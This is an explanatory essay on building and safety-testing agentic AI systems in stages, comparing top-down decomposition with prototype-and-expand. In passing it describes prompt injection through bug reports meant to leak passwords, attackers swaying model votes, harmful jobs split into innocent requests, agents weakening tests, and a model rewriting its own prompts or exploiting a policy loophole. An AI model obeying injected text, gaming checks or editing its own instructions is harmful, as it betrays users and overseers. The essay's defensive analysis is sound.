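# Building and Safety-Testing Agentic AI Systems in Stages

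## What is an agentic system made of, and what is a stage?

An agentic AI system combines a trained model, usually a large language model (LLM), with ordinary software that lets the model work on a task over many steps. The system can search files, run programs, send messages and change records. It takes in the results and continues until the task is complete or a person steps in, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and waits. Companies use agentic systems to write code, answer customers, do research and operate other software.

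Agentic systems take actions, so their mistakes can delete a file or leak a password. Developers therefore have reason to build and release them in steps, loosening the limits as they gather evidence of good behaviour. They can disagree about whether to plan the whole system first or get something small running, which tests to run when, and how much good behaviour to require before loosening the limits. The answers depend partly on what the system is made of, because engineers can check most of its parts, but not the model, against a written requirement.

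### One run, step by step

Suppose a company sets up an agent to fix bugs in its code. The agent reads bug reports, edits the code, runs the tests and merges each fix into the main version. It receives a report that the login page accepts an empty password.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle such a run would follow, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. First, the software around the model puts together a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the request itself. The software sends the prompt to the model, which produces text that is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to display the login code.

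The model cannot open the file itself, so the surrounding software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now contains the login code, so the model's next output might be an edit, and the one after that a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the software adds the error message to the prompt too. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, only a message such as "I fixed the empty-password bug". The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results is called the run's trajectory.

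Memory in this design is mostly the prompt. Codex resends the conversation with every call to the model, so earlier findings are available only while they remain in the conversation. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) presents OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that accumulates knowledge about a project this way.

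*Building effective agents*, by the developer Anthropic, uses "agentic systems" as the umbrella term for workflows, whose steps follow paths fixed in code, and agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. The bug-fixer is an agent by this definition because nobody decided beforehand how many files it would open, or in what order. A workflow version would always make one LLM call to find the faulty file and a second to write the fix, and then a program would run the tests and stop if any failed.

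Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. The line between the two is a bit blurry in practice, because one of Anthropic's workflow patterns gives a central LLM a good deal of freedom to invent subtasks during the run and hand them to other LLMs.

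### Learned and specified parts

| Part | In the bug-fixing agent | Learned or specified? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes which file to open, what to edit and when to stop | Learned |
| Scaffold | Builds the prompt, runs tool calls, returns results, enforces a step limit | Specified |
| Tools | File reader, editor, command line, test runner, merge command | Specified, unless a tool itself calls a model |
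| Memory | The conversation so far and notes from earlier sessions | Specified storage; a model may write the contents |
| Permissions | Folders the agent may change, commands that need approval | Specified where code enforces them; otherwise they depend on the model's compliance |

A specified component has a stated requirement that engineers can test it against. If the merge command must refuse any change with a failing test, an engineer can feed it such a change and see whether it refuses. Learned components are hard to test. They get their behaviour from training on data, and no document gives the right output for every input. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) cites co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such models are "grown more than they are built", in that researchers set the conditions but can't always predict which capabilities will emerge.

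*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) divides an agentic system into a generative model and the architecture around it. The model supplies the policy, meaning how to reason and what to propose, and the architecture checks, carries out, limits and records the proposals. In the paper's example, an agent manages the batteries of a vehicle fleet. When a battery overheats, the model suggests a cause and a remedy. Software with specified behavior then checks the proposed commands and runs a simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, the software permits only a reversible reduction in power. If any check fails, it does nothing to the vehicle and alerts a person.

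A permission rule such as "do not edit anything" can be an instruction to the model, which is a learned component, or it can be enforced by code, which is a specified one. OpenDev has five layers of protection. The outermost is text in the prompt, such as a policy on risky actions, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it. The other four are code. In OpenDev's planning mode, for instance, the model gets only tools that read, so it has no editing tool to call if it tries to change a file.

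Writers disagree on what to call the software around the model. AISafety.info defines scaffolding as code built around an LLM to extend what it can do, and excludes changes to the model's internals such as further training. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. Bui uses "scaffolding" for what assembles the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs it afterwards. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both.

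Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also lists the environment as a separate component, because the same agent can reach different data, with different stakes, on a company network than on someone's phone.

### What can go wrong

Most of these failures need no malice from anyone, and several involve a model that is working quite well.

1. **Reading the report.** A vague report leaves the model to guess what the customer meant. Worse, if outsiders can file reports, an attacker can hide instructions in one, for example to copy the company's passwords into the fix. This is prompt injection, and Anthropic concedes that its own layered defences do not guarantee protection against it.
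2. **Building the prompt.** The engineers may think the limits cover more than they do. The Codex sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, applies only to the built-in command-line tool. As Bolin notes, tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.
3. **Producing the next output.** The model may blame the wrong file or call a function that does not exist. Later steps then build on the error.
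4. **Calling a tool.** A command may destroy data, or an edit may overwrite changes that a colleague made after the agent read the file. OpenDev has checks for both. Duller mistakes count too: Anthropic found that a coding agent mishandled relative file paths once it had moved to another folder, and cured this by making the tool demand full paths.
5. **Reading the result.** Passing tests may miss the real problem. The edit could reject an empty password but accept a single space, or break a feature that no test covers. Anthropic still considers human review crucial for checking that a fix suits the wider system.
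6. **Updating memory.** Compaction may drop a warning from early in the run. Bui also describes instructions losing their hold over long sessions, which OpenDev counters by inserting reminders near the point of decision.
7. **Choosing the next step.** The agent may press on when it should ask, loop without progress, or stop early and report a success that never happened. Anthropic reports that its Claude models check in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. That is encouraging, though a rate of questions can't show whether they were the right questions.
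8. **Merging.** The faulty change becomes part of the company's product. Requiring a person's approval helps only if the person reads what they approve, and Anthropic says users sometimes tune out repeated requests.

### Stages, gates and the tests behind them

A stage is a period of development or use with fixed limits on what the system can do and access. A gate is the evidence and decision needed before the system enters the next stage. The bug-fixer's first stage might confine it to a sandbox with a copy of the code, where it can propose fixes but not merge them. The gate to the next stage might require good results on two hundred old bugs, no case of the agent weakening a test to make it pass, and a named engineer's signature.

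"Stage" and "gate" are both familiar terms from product development. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a process of typically five stages, each with prescribed tasks and each preceded by a gate that serves as a quality check and a "go/kill" decision. According to Stage-Gate's own description, at each gate the project team presents what it learned in the last stage, and managers measure the project against set criteria. The decision at a product gate is mostly about whether to release money. For an agent, the more important decision is whether to grant it more authority, and if the answer is no, the agent can simply stay at its current stage.

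OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly describes three stages for new models: research in sandboxed environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance. During research, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. This is OpenAI's own account, so it is weak evidence of how strict the reviews are. OpenAI does say it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

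Gates can also fall within a stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. A gate's position can also depend on the model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development.

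The evidence at a gate comes largely from two kinds of test. One is a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do when it tries. For a bug like the empty-password one, Anthropic sketches an evaluation that runs tests with empty and missing passwords, scans the new code for faults, checks the security log for a blocked login, and confirms that the agent ran the tests itself. Anthropic also distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the actual state of the environment at the end. The score measures the model and scaffold together, so a better scaffold may raise it with no change to the model. For that reason, AISafety.info says safety evaluators should use dedicated scaffolding to push a model to its limits, since users will try the same after release. This is called elicitation.

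A behavioural safety evaluation measures what the system tends to do, including whether it stays within its instructions. Testers might forbid the bug-fixer to touch the payment code and then give it a bug whose quickest fix is in that code. A larger example is the research group Apollo Research's planned work inside OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of that work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess, among other claims, that models do not try to subvert their developers' intentions under strong testing, and that they have not tried to do so during internal use.

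The same trajectory can look good on one kind of test and bad on the other. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer. That judgment seems right to me if the test is meant to measure capability, but an evaluator testing whether the model respects the intent of a policy could reasonably mark the solution down.

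### Two ways to build it

A team chooses how much freedom the model has during a run and, separately, the order in which to build the system. The team could build the same bug-fixer in either of two orders.

In top-down decomposition, the team divides the task into subtasks and defines the interfaces between them before building the parts. For the bug-fixer, the team would first decide what the report reader passes to the fault finder, what the fault finder passes to the patch writer, and so on through to the merge.

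In prototype-and-expand, the team builds a small system that works from end to end, then adds to it based on what they learn from tests and use. The first version of the bug-fixer might correct only spelling mistakes in error messages and leave every merge to a person. Later versions could handle harder bugs and use more tools.

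## What does top-down decomposition offer?

Top-down decomposition comes from software engineering, where programmers divide large jobs into small ones so that people can write, understand and change the program. Developers who apply it to agents want the same benefits. Some also hope it will make agents safer, because they expect an agent made of small parts that exchange readable messages to be easier to watch and limit.

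### Dividing by steps or by decisions

Niklaus Wirth described a classic form of the method in 1971 and called it stepwise refinement. The programmer starts with one statement of what the program must do, replaces it with a few more detailed instructions, and keeps breaking those down until every instruction can be written directly in the programming language. The programmer also describes the data in more detail along the way. Floyd (2005), in *The Paradigms of Programming*, a reprint of his 1978 Turing Award lecture, describes stepwise refinement as breaking a problem into "a very small number of simpler subproblems".

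For the bug-fixing agent, the opening statement might be "repair the reported bug". The first refinement turns it into five jobs: reproduce the bug, find the fault, write a patch, test it and merge it. "Reproduce the bug" then becomes "work out from the report what the user did, write a test that fails for the same reason, and run it". The report starts as free text and becomes a record with fields for the page, the input, the expected result and the actual result. The team can give each job to a model with a short prompt, or to an ordinary program if the job needs no judgment.

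Stepwise refinement doesn't specify which of many possible divisions to choose. Parnas (1972) examined this choice in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, using a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, makes extra versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. Most programmers would give each step its own module, with one each for reading, shifting words, alphabetising and printing, and a fifth to run the other four. This works, but every module depends on how the lines are stored in memory. If the programmers later decide not to keep all the lines in memory at once, they must change every module.

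Parnas proposed that each module should instead hide one design decision from the rest. In his version, only a line-storage module depends on how the program stores text. The other modules call its functions to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 40, so a change in storage affects one module. The interfaces also consist of function names and parameters rather than table layouts, so separate groups can start work sooner. Parnas conceded that all the calls between modules could slow the program down, and he found a mistake in his own design, which needlessly specified the order of the shifting module's output. His evidence was a reasoned comparison and a class project, on a program that a good programmer could finish in a week or two.

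By Parnas's standard, the five-job bug-fixer is badly divided. Suppose the fault finder passes the patch writer a file name and a line number. A bug that spans three files won't fit that format, so the team has to change the fault finder, the patch writer and perhaps the tester. Following Parnas, the team would list the decisions most likely to change and hide each one in its own module. These might include how to search the code, which model writes the patches, how to treat text from outsiders, and who authorises a merge. The merge module could take a proposed change and return only whether it may be merged. The company could then start with a human reviewer and later let automatic checks approve spelling fixes, without changing the patch writer.

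Parnas's modules hide their workings from each other, but engineers can still inspect any of them. Hiding a module's workings works less well when the module contains a model. The interface to Parnas's line storage module specifies nearly everything other modules need to know about it. But if a team replaces a model and keeps the same interface, the new model may write patches in a different style and make different mistakes, and the team may have tuned the rest of the system to the old model's style and mistakes.

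### Why small parts might be safer

In a bug-fixer split into parts, the fault finder has to write down which file it identifies as the source of the bug, and why, before the patch writer starts. A person or a program can stop a bad idea at that point. Engineers can also give each part only the access its job requires. The part that reads bug reports handles text from strangers, so it gets no tools. A prompt injection then can't make it copy the company's passwords, although the reader could still pass the hidden instruction along in its summary. If the patch writer performs poorly, the team can replace it without changing the other parts.

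Eric Drexler's 2022 open agency model applies this thinking to an agent's power to act. It separates proposing plans, choosing one, carrying it out and assessing the result, and lets different models and people contribute to each step. In the bug-fixer, several models might each propose a repair, and another might list the risks of each proposal. An engineer would choose a repair, a model that can write only to the login folder would make the change, and a different model would compare the result with the approved plan. No model could both choose a plan and execute it. AutoGPT, a popular agent from 2023, did little to separate these steps. It planned and acted in one continuous loop, and a single model call could do a major part of the planning or the acting.

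Factored cognition, an idea developed by the research organisation Ought, divides the thinking. A worker splits a hard question into sub-questions and passes each to another worker, who sees only what that sub-question requires and may split it again. The answers then travel back up. "Is the login system safe now?" is hard to answer directly, but "does any other page still call the old password check?" takes one search. The hope is that people can check a series of small steps even when they can't judge the final answer. (Iterated decomposition, a later variant, revises the division after looking at failures, which brings it closer to prototype-and-expand.)

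AI safety researchers also debated in 2023 where an agent's pursuit of goals should come from. A model that only predicts text isn't much of an agent. Developers can turn it into one with a scaffold that states a goal, asks the model for a plan and feeds the steps back one at a time. They can also fine-tune it, training it further with rewards for completing tasks. With a scaffold, engineers can read and edit the goal and subgoals because they are written as sentences. Fine-tuning changes numbers inside the model, so engineers may see it succeed without knowing what goal it has learned. A model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to fix bugs or to make tests pass by any available means.

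Supporters of the scaffold approach concluded that developers should fine-tune models for local qualities, such as truthful answers, and leave the scaffold to pursue larger goals. They also warned against automatically searching for the scaffold that scores best on one fixed task, because the winning design might pass messages whose real function nobody understands.

This argument works well for goals that come from the scaffold. It is weaker for a mixed system, because a model that has acquired aims in training may write plans that misrepresent those aims. Text can also mislead when the model has no such aims. Researchers found strings of characters that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, though nothing in the strings would have warned a human reader. Replaceable parts also carry a risk, because an agent with enough access can replace them itself. If the bug-fixer's own prompts are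 stored in the code it edits, one carelessly granted permission would let it rewrite its instructions.

### A million steps without an error

Reliability is another reason to divide a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem by dividing a task as finely as possible and putting every step to a vote.

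The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study from 2025, leading models that had to write out the full solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

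Meyerson and colleagues instead made a fresh model call for every move. Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which went to the next call. Calls received no other history of the run, so earlier confusion could not build up in the prompt.

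For each step, the system, MAKER, collected answers until one led every other by k votes. To calculate how often this picks the right answer, suppose that each vote is independently right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case.

Take any order of votes in which the right answer wins after n wrong votes. It must contain n + k right votes, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1−p)^n. Now swap every vote, right for wrong. The wrong answer wins the swapped race, which has probability (1−p)^(n+k) × p^n. Divide the first probability by the second and n cancels out, leaving (p/(1−p))^k. Every race that the right answer wins pairs with exactly one that it loses, so the overall odds in its favour are p^k to (1−p)^k. Some answer always wins in the end, and therefore:

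P(step correct) = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, the chance of no errors at all is this number raised to the power s. With p = 0.99 and the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | effectively zero |
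| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 107 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | about 1.1 | about 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 0.01 | about 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, while the average number of votes per step rises only from about three to about four between the last two rows. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

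This works only if the task is divided finely. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves before a vote, only about 1 answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and matching correct answers would take a very long time to appear. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random samples of steps and projected what each would cost. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and calculated that a lead of three votes would give it at least a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula, this requires each vote to be right about 99.6% of the time. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

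### What the voting rule assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and a first check supported this, since two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps never failed on the same step. In the full run, independent errors would have made the first two votes both wrong on at most one or two steps. The real count was much higher when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers above roughly 700 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) were right only about 90% of the time, often because the model had started reasoning in circles. MAKER therefore discarded overlong and misformatted answers and asked the model again, which removed some of the shared errors.

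One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top when it was really disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers agreed on the move but wrote the resulting stack in two different ways, so their votes were split between two candidates. That was a bit lucky, since the right answer would have had a smaller lead if those votes had been counted together.

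One step like this can lower the chance of a perfect run from 99% to about 83%. This happens if votes on that step are right 60% of the time, because a lead of four then gets the step right only about 84% of the time. Extra votes help only when the right answer is more likely than any other answer. If votes are right only 40% of the time, the same rule gets the step right about 16% of the time, which is worse than using a single answer.

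The bug-fixer could easily break this condition. If a hidden instruction in a bug report fools one copy of the model, it will probably fool most of them, and the attacker's answer will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models or reworded prompts, which might fail in different places, but every voter would still read the same report. Votes would also be harder to count, because two good patches for the empty-password bug will rarely match character for character, so something has to decide whether they are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using an LLM for this, but that adds another learned component that can make errors.

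The second assumption is that a correct decomposition is already known. The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt and defined a step as one move, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could also have solved it. They wanted to isolate execution, the ability to carry out clear instructions many times over, and the experiment provides strong evidence about that but little evidence about planning.

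MAKER also divides its work by processing steps, which Parnas advised against. This works for the puzzle because every step has the same form and the format of the position never needs to change, conditions that few software projects meet.

Meyerson and colleagues also claim safety benefits. They expect agents with a narrow view and purpose to be easier to sandbox and audit, independent votes to make collusion harder, and small models to avoid some dangers of powerful ones. These are reasonable hopes, but the experiment did not test them, because its disk puzzle contained no passwords to leak and gave the agents no reason to collude.

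### Tasks that nobody knows how to divide

For many tasks, most of the work is figuring out how to divide them. A developer who receives the empty-password report doesn't know whether the fault is in the web page, the server or a library written by another company, and what they find in each search changes where they look next. The five-job plan still applies, but most of the difficulty is in "find the fault", and splitting that job into steps that a model will usually get right requires already knowing a good deal about the answer.

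A model could work out how to divide a task during the run. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the multiplication of large numbers, which language models find hard. In some calls, the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals. The system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve directly. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This promising result shows that people don't have to write every decomposition by hand. But multiplication has well-known methods for splitting it up and an answer that anyone can check. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or for which finding a division would take too much computation.

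A wrong division may also take a lot of work to undo. Once a team has written prompts, permissions and tests for five parts, it has a reason to keep them, even if the first week of real bug reports suggests that three would have been better.

### When every part does its job and the whole fails

In the Towers of Hanoi, the strategy guarantees that a million correct moves solve the puzzle. Most tasks lack that guarantee.

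Suppose the report reader correctly records that the login page accepts an empty password. The fault finder identifies the form that sends the password, the patch writer adds a check to the form, and the tester confirms that the page now refuses an empty password. But the company's phone app sends passwords straight to the server without using the form, and the server still accepts an empty one. The vulnerability remains even though every part met its requirement, so voting would not have helped.

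The division itself can cause such failures. A patch writer that sees only one file can't leak the rest of the code, but it also can't notice the phone app. A narrow view also makes it harder for a part to recognise harm. An attacker could split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. A map-reduce design, which spreads a job over parallel workers and merges their answers, has the same weakness if no worker sees the whole job. Designers can add a reviewer with a wide view, or use top-down hazard analysis, which starts from outcomes the company must prevent and traces how the parts could produce them together. But the reviewer has to judge the whole problem, which is the sort of hard judgment decomposition was supposed to avoid.

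### Training the whole agent

The last objection is that agents trained end to end may outperform agents whose structure people design. A sceptic raised it in the 2023 debate, in reply to a defence of language-model agents as systems whose parts solve tasks people understand and communicate in ways people can follow. The sceptic said that splitting tasks this way improved performance on almost nothing, and gave AutoGPT as an example of an agent that did not work. The sceptic expected developers instead to put a model in a complicated environment, reward it for finishing the task, and let it find its own way of planning, which would make the agent hard to audit.

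Defenders cited Voyager as a counterexample, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well using a scaffold around a language model. Its developers removed parts of the scaffold one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Scaffolds are also much cheaper than training runs, so someone will often get a scaffolded agent to do a task passably before anyone trains a model to do it well. The sceptic suspected that outsiders built scaffolds because they could not retrain the best models, and that a company like OpenAI would probably just train.

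The sceptic's view draws on a lesson that the researcher Richard Sutton took from seventy years of AI research. Methods that rely on built-in human knowledge tend to do well at first, but general methods that use more computation later overtake them. A hand-designed list of subtasks is a form of built-in human knowledge.

The sceptic has mostly been right about training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind the coding agent it launched in 2025, to keep running tests until they passed. In the Codex loop that Bolin describes, the model decides the order of work rather than following a fixed sequence of fault finder, patch writer and tester.

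The defenders were also right to predict that agents trained for results would go on using steps and tools that people recognise. A Codex trajectory consists largely of commands, file edits and test results that a programmer can read. It is a good record of what the agent did but a less reliable guide to why, because much of the agent's skill at pursuing a goal now comes from training, the source that proponents of the transparency argument warned about.

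The outcome of this argument matters less for permissions. A team can leave the search for a bug entirely to a trained model and still decide from the top that only the merge module holds the credential for changing the main code. That boundary follows Parnas's rule, and it holds whether or not anyone understands how the model found the bug.

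## What does starting with a prototype and expanding it offer?

With prototype-and-expand, the first version's failures show the team where the hard parts of the bug-fixer are, whereas a team that divides the bug-fixer into parts from the top down has to guess. Software engineers, robot builders and LLM developers have all used some form of this method, and they differ mainly in how they choose what to add next.

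### Growing a program from a skeleton

In 1975, *Iterative enhancement* recommended starting with a simple version of a skeletal part of the project and improving it until it does the whole job. Its authors, Basili and Turner, developed a production compiler this way. They did not object to top-down design itself, and presented their technique as a practical way to do stepwise refinement. But in a passage quoted in Elegant Code's *Origins of the Craft*, they warned that dividing a system well requires a good understanding of both the problem and its solution. They added that people struggle to get a good design on the first try, even if they have built something similar before.

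The team keeps a project control list of the work left before the program is finished. Each step either extends the program or redesigns part of it, as XP123's *Iterative Enhancement and XP-Style Design* explains. The bug-fixer's first list might include "handle bugs that span several files" and "accept reports from outsiders". After a week of use, the team might add a task nobody had thought of, such as "stop the agent from editing test files".

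Larman and Basili, in *History of Iterative and Incremental Development*, trace the practice of starting small and expanding to the mid-1950s, before it had a name. Programmers on Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, worked in half-day iterations, wrote tests before each small addition and reviewed every change. They also worked top-down, using stubs (placeholders for parts they had not yet written).

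Basili and Zelkowitz (1979) associated iterative enhancement with one-of-a-kind projects whose specifications are partly unknown or likely to change, although they did not recommend starting a project with such specifications. Teams that build agents have little choice but to do so, because the model is a learned component.

A project control list doesn't specify which item the team should do first. Boehm (1988), in *A spiral model of software development and enhancement*, proposed choosing the next task by risk. In each cycle of the spiral, the team sets its objectives, compares ways of meeting them, and identifies the largest remaining risk. It then does whatever work would best reduce that risk, checks the result, and plans the next cycle. The team builds a prototype if the main risk is that users won't like the product, or writes detailed interfaces first, as in top-down decomposition,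 if the main risk is that parts made by different groups won't fit together.

For the bug-fixer, the largest risk at the start might be that the model can't find faults in this company's code. The team could check this with little work by trying the model on twenty old bugs in a sandbox, with no merge command. If the model does well, the largest risk might then be that an attacker hides instructions in a bug report. The team would next build a report reader without tools and test it with such attacks, even if customers would prefer an agent that fixes harder bugs.

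The spiral model is only as good as the team's ranking of risks, because a team won't build anything to address a danger it hasn't thought of. Boehm acknowledged difficulties in using the 1988 version. He later described adding anchor point milestones, which serve much the same purpose as gates (Boehm, 2000). At these fixed points, the people with a stake in the project decide whether to commit to the next phase.

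### A robot that works from its first layer

In the 1980s, designers of mobile robots usually divided the control system by function. One part handled sensing, and others built a map, planned, carried out the plan and drove the motors. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, pointed out that such a robot can't run until every part exists. A change to one part can also force changes in its neighbours, the same problem Parnas found in programs divided by processing step.

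Brooks divided the system by behaviour. He listed eight levels of competence:

- **Level 0:** avoid contact with objects.
- **Level 1:** wander without hitting things.
- **Level 2:** head for distant places that look reachable.
- **Level 3:** build a map and plan routes.
- **Levels 4 to 7:** notice changes, reason about identifiable objects, carry out plans that change the world, and predict how objects will behave.

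The builders first make a complete robot that can avoid obstacles, which is level 0. They debug it thoroughly and never alter it again. Then they add a second layer, which can read data from the first and replace some of its signals. If the second layer doesn't produce an output in time, the first keeps running and the robot still avoids obstacles. The builders therefore have a working robot early and can test each addition on it. Brooks also refused to build a simplified world for the robot, since a robot that works among perfect blocks may fail in a real room.

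The 1986 robot wandered around laboratories and computer rooms but did not yet make maps or use an arm. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reported that a series of robots built on these principles was by then operating in ordinary offices without supervision. One layered robot, Herbert, could find and collect soda cans. But Brooks conceded in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that nothing yet built came close to what many people dreamed of, and that critics wanted a better theoretical justification. These results support layering for navigation and simple errands. They are much weaker evidence for layering at the upper levels, where a robot has to reason and plan, as the bug-fixer must for most of its work.

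The bug-fixer could have layers too. The first might only answer questions about the code, the second might propose patches, and the third might test them. In Brooks's design, higher layers can override lower ones, which is useful when a robot should stop wandering and go somewhere. But a sandbox rule has to hold no matter what the team adds later. The advice to debug a layer and then leave it alone is also hard to follow when every layer uses the same model, because upgrading the model changes them all.

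### Dividing only the step that fails

Ought, the organisation behind factored cognition, later built a method for language models that combines a quick start with a careful division of the task. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, used it to improve how Elicit, Ought's research assistant, answered questions about scientific papers. One question was whether a medical trial used a placebo, and if so, what it was. The method has five steps:

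1. **Start with a minimal division.** The first version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, then asked a model to answer from it.
2. **Run it on examples with known answers.** The researchers had correct answers for a set of papers.
3. **Score the results.** They compared the program's answers with the correct ones.
4. **Find the step that failed.** A tool called ICE recorded the input and output of every step, so a developer could see whether the program had chosen the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.
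5. **Fix that step and repeat from step 2.** The fix might divide the step further, give it more context or reword its prompt. The developers stop when the program is good enough or the budget runs out.

The first version misclassified 14 of 48 trials. All 14 did use a placebo, and in every case the search step had missed the clearest passage about it. The researchers replaced the search with two new methods. One checked what each paragraph implied about a placebo and combined the results. The other listed the groups of patients in the trial and checked whether any had received a placebo. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

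The ICE records showed that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph route. The patient-group route resembled the researchers' own reasoning, but it contributed little because it repeatedly returned "unclear" as its answer. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, classifying only two fewer trials correctly than the full system. However, its descriptions of the placebo were only 10% accurate, compared with 65% for the full system.

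In the second case study, the program had to list a paper's experiments, the groups in each, and how well participants had followed the treatment (adherence). At first, 53% of its adherence answers were right. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraphs by hand, accuracy rose to 77%. Perfect search could therefore add 24 percentage points, and any further gain had to come from the answering step. Better search raised accuracy to 61%, and adding worked examples to the answering prompt raised it to 70%. Some additions lowered accuracy, such as a step that filtered the chosen paragraphs a second time, which reduced it from 61% to 54%.

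For the third case study, Reppert and colleagues took the best design from the second and tried it on 100 questions about language-processing papers.

| Case study | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Say whether the trial used one | 71% | 98% |
| Placebo | Describe it | 25% | 65% |
| Participant flow | List the experiments | 40% | 70% |
| Participant flow | List the groups | 55% | 86% |
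| Participant flow | Report adherence | 53% | 70% |
| Language-processing papers | Answer readers' questions | 38% | 69% |

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The main model was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and most of the gains came from helping it use long papers. A current model can take in a whole paper at once, so the same divisions might help much less. The tests were also small, and the placebo description test had only 20 trials. Reppert and colleagues describe the test sets as held out, but they diagnosed 14 errors, the same number the first version made on the 48 test trials, so the test papers may have influenced the fixes a little.

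Iterated decomposition begins with a working program, as in prototype-and-expand, and grows into a set of subtasks with readable results passed between them, as in top-down decomposition. The team adds a division only after a test shows where one might help, so less of the design rests on guesses. The tests need correct answers to score against, which were available for questions about placebos but are harder to get for a question like "is this patch safe?".

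### Adding parts and taking them away

In December 2024, Anthropic suggested a similar rule for whole systems. It advised starting with a single LLM call, supported by retrieved documents and examples, which it said is usually enough for many applications. If tests show that one call falls short, the team can try a workflow or an agent, but should add complexity only when this demonstrably improves the results. Anthropic also suggested calling the model directly at first, because frameworks can hide the prompts and responses that developers need when debugging.

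The advice on where to start had changed by March 2026. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends trying the task with a single agent whose prompt lists the steps, and splitting it into a workflow only if the agent can't do it reliably. The team can then use the agent's failures to choose which workflow to try, and its score as a baseline. But the easiest design to build may now be the one that gives the model the most freedom, so a team that starts there needs to set firm permissions from the first day.

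Measuring against a baseline can also show that an addition helps only slightly. Anthropic reports that letting its model Opus 4.6 hand work to subagents improved results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. Whether this gain justifies the extra cost and complexity depends on the task.

In another post from March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic describes building and then simplifying a three-agent scaffold for writing whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a product specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for bugs. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical detail because a mistake there would spread into everything built from it.

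The engineer asked both this scaffold and a lone agent to create a program for making retro video games. The lone agent's version looked reasonable at first, but the characters in the game did not respond to input. The full scaffold cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game the engineer could play, although the character eventually reached a wall too large to jump over.

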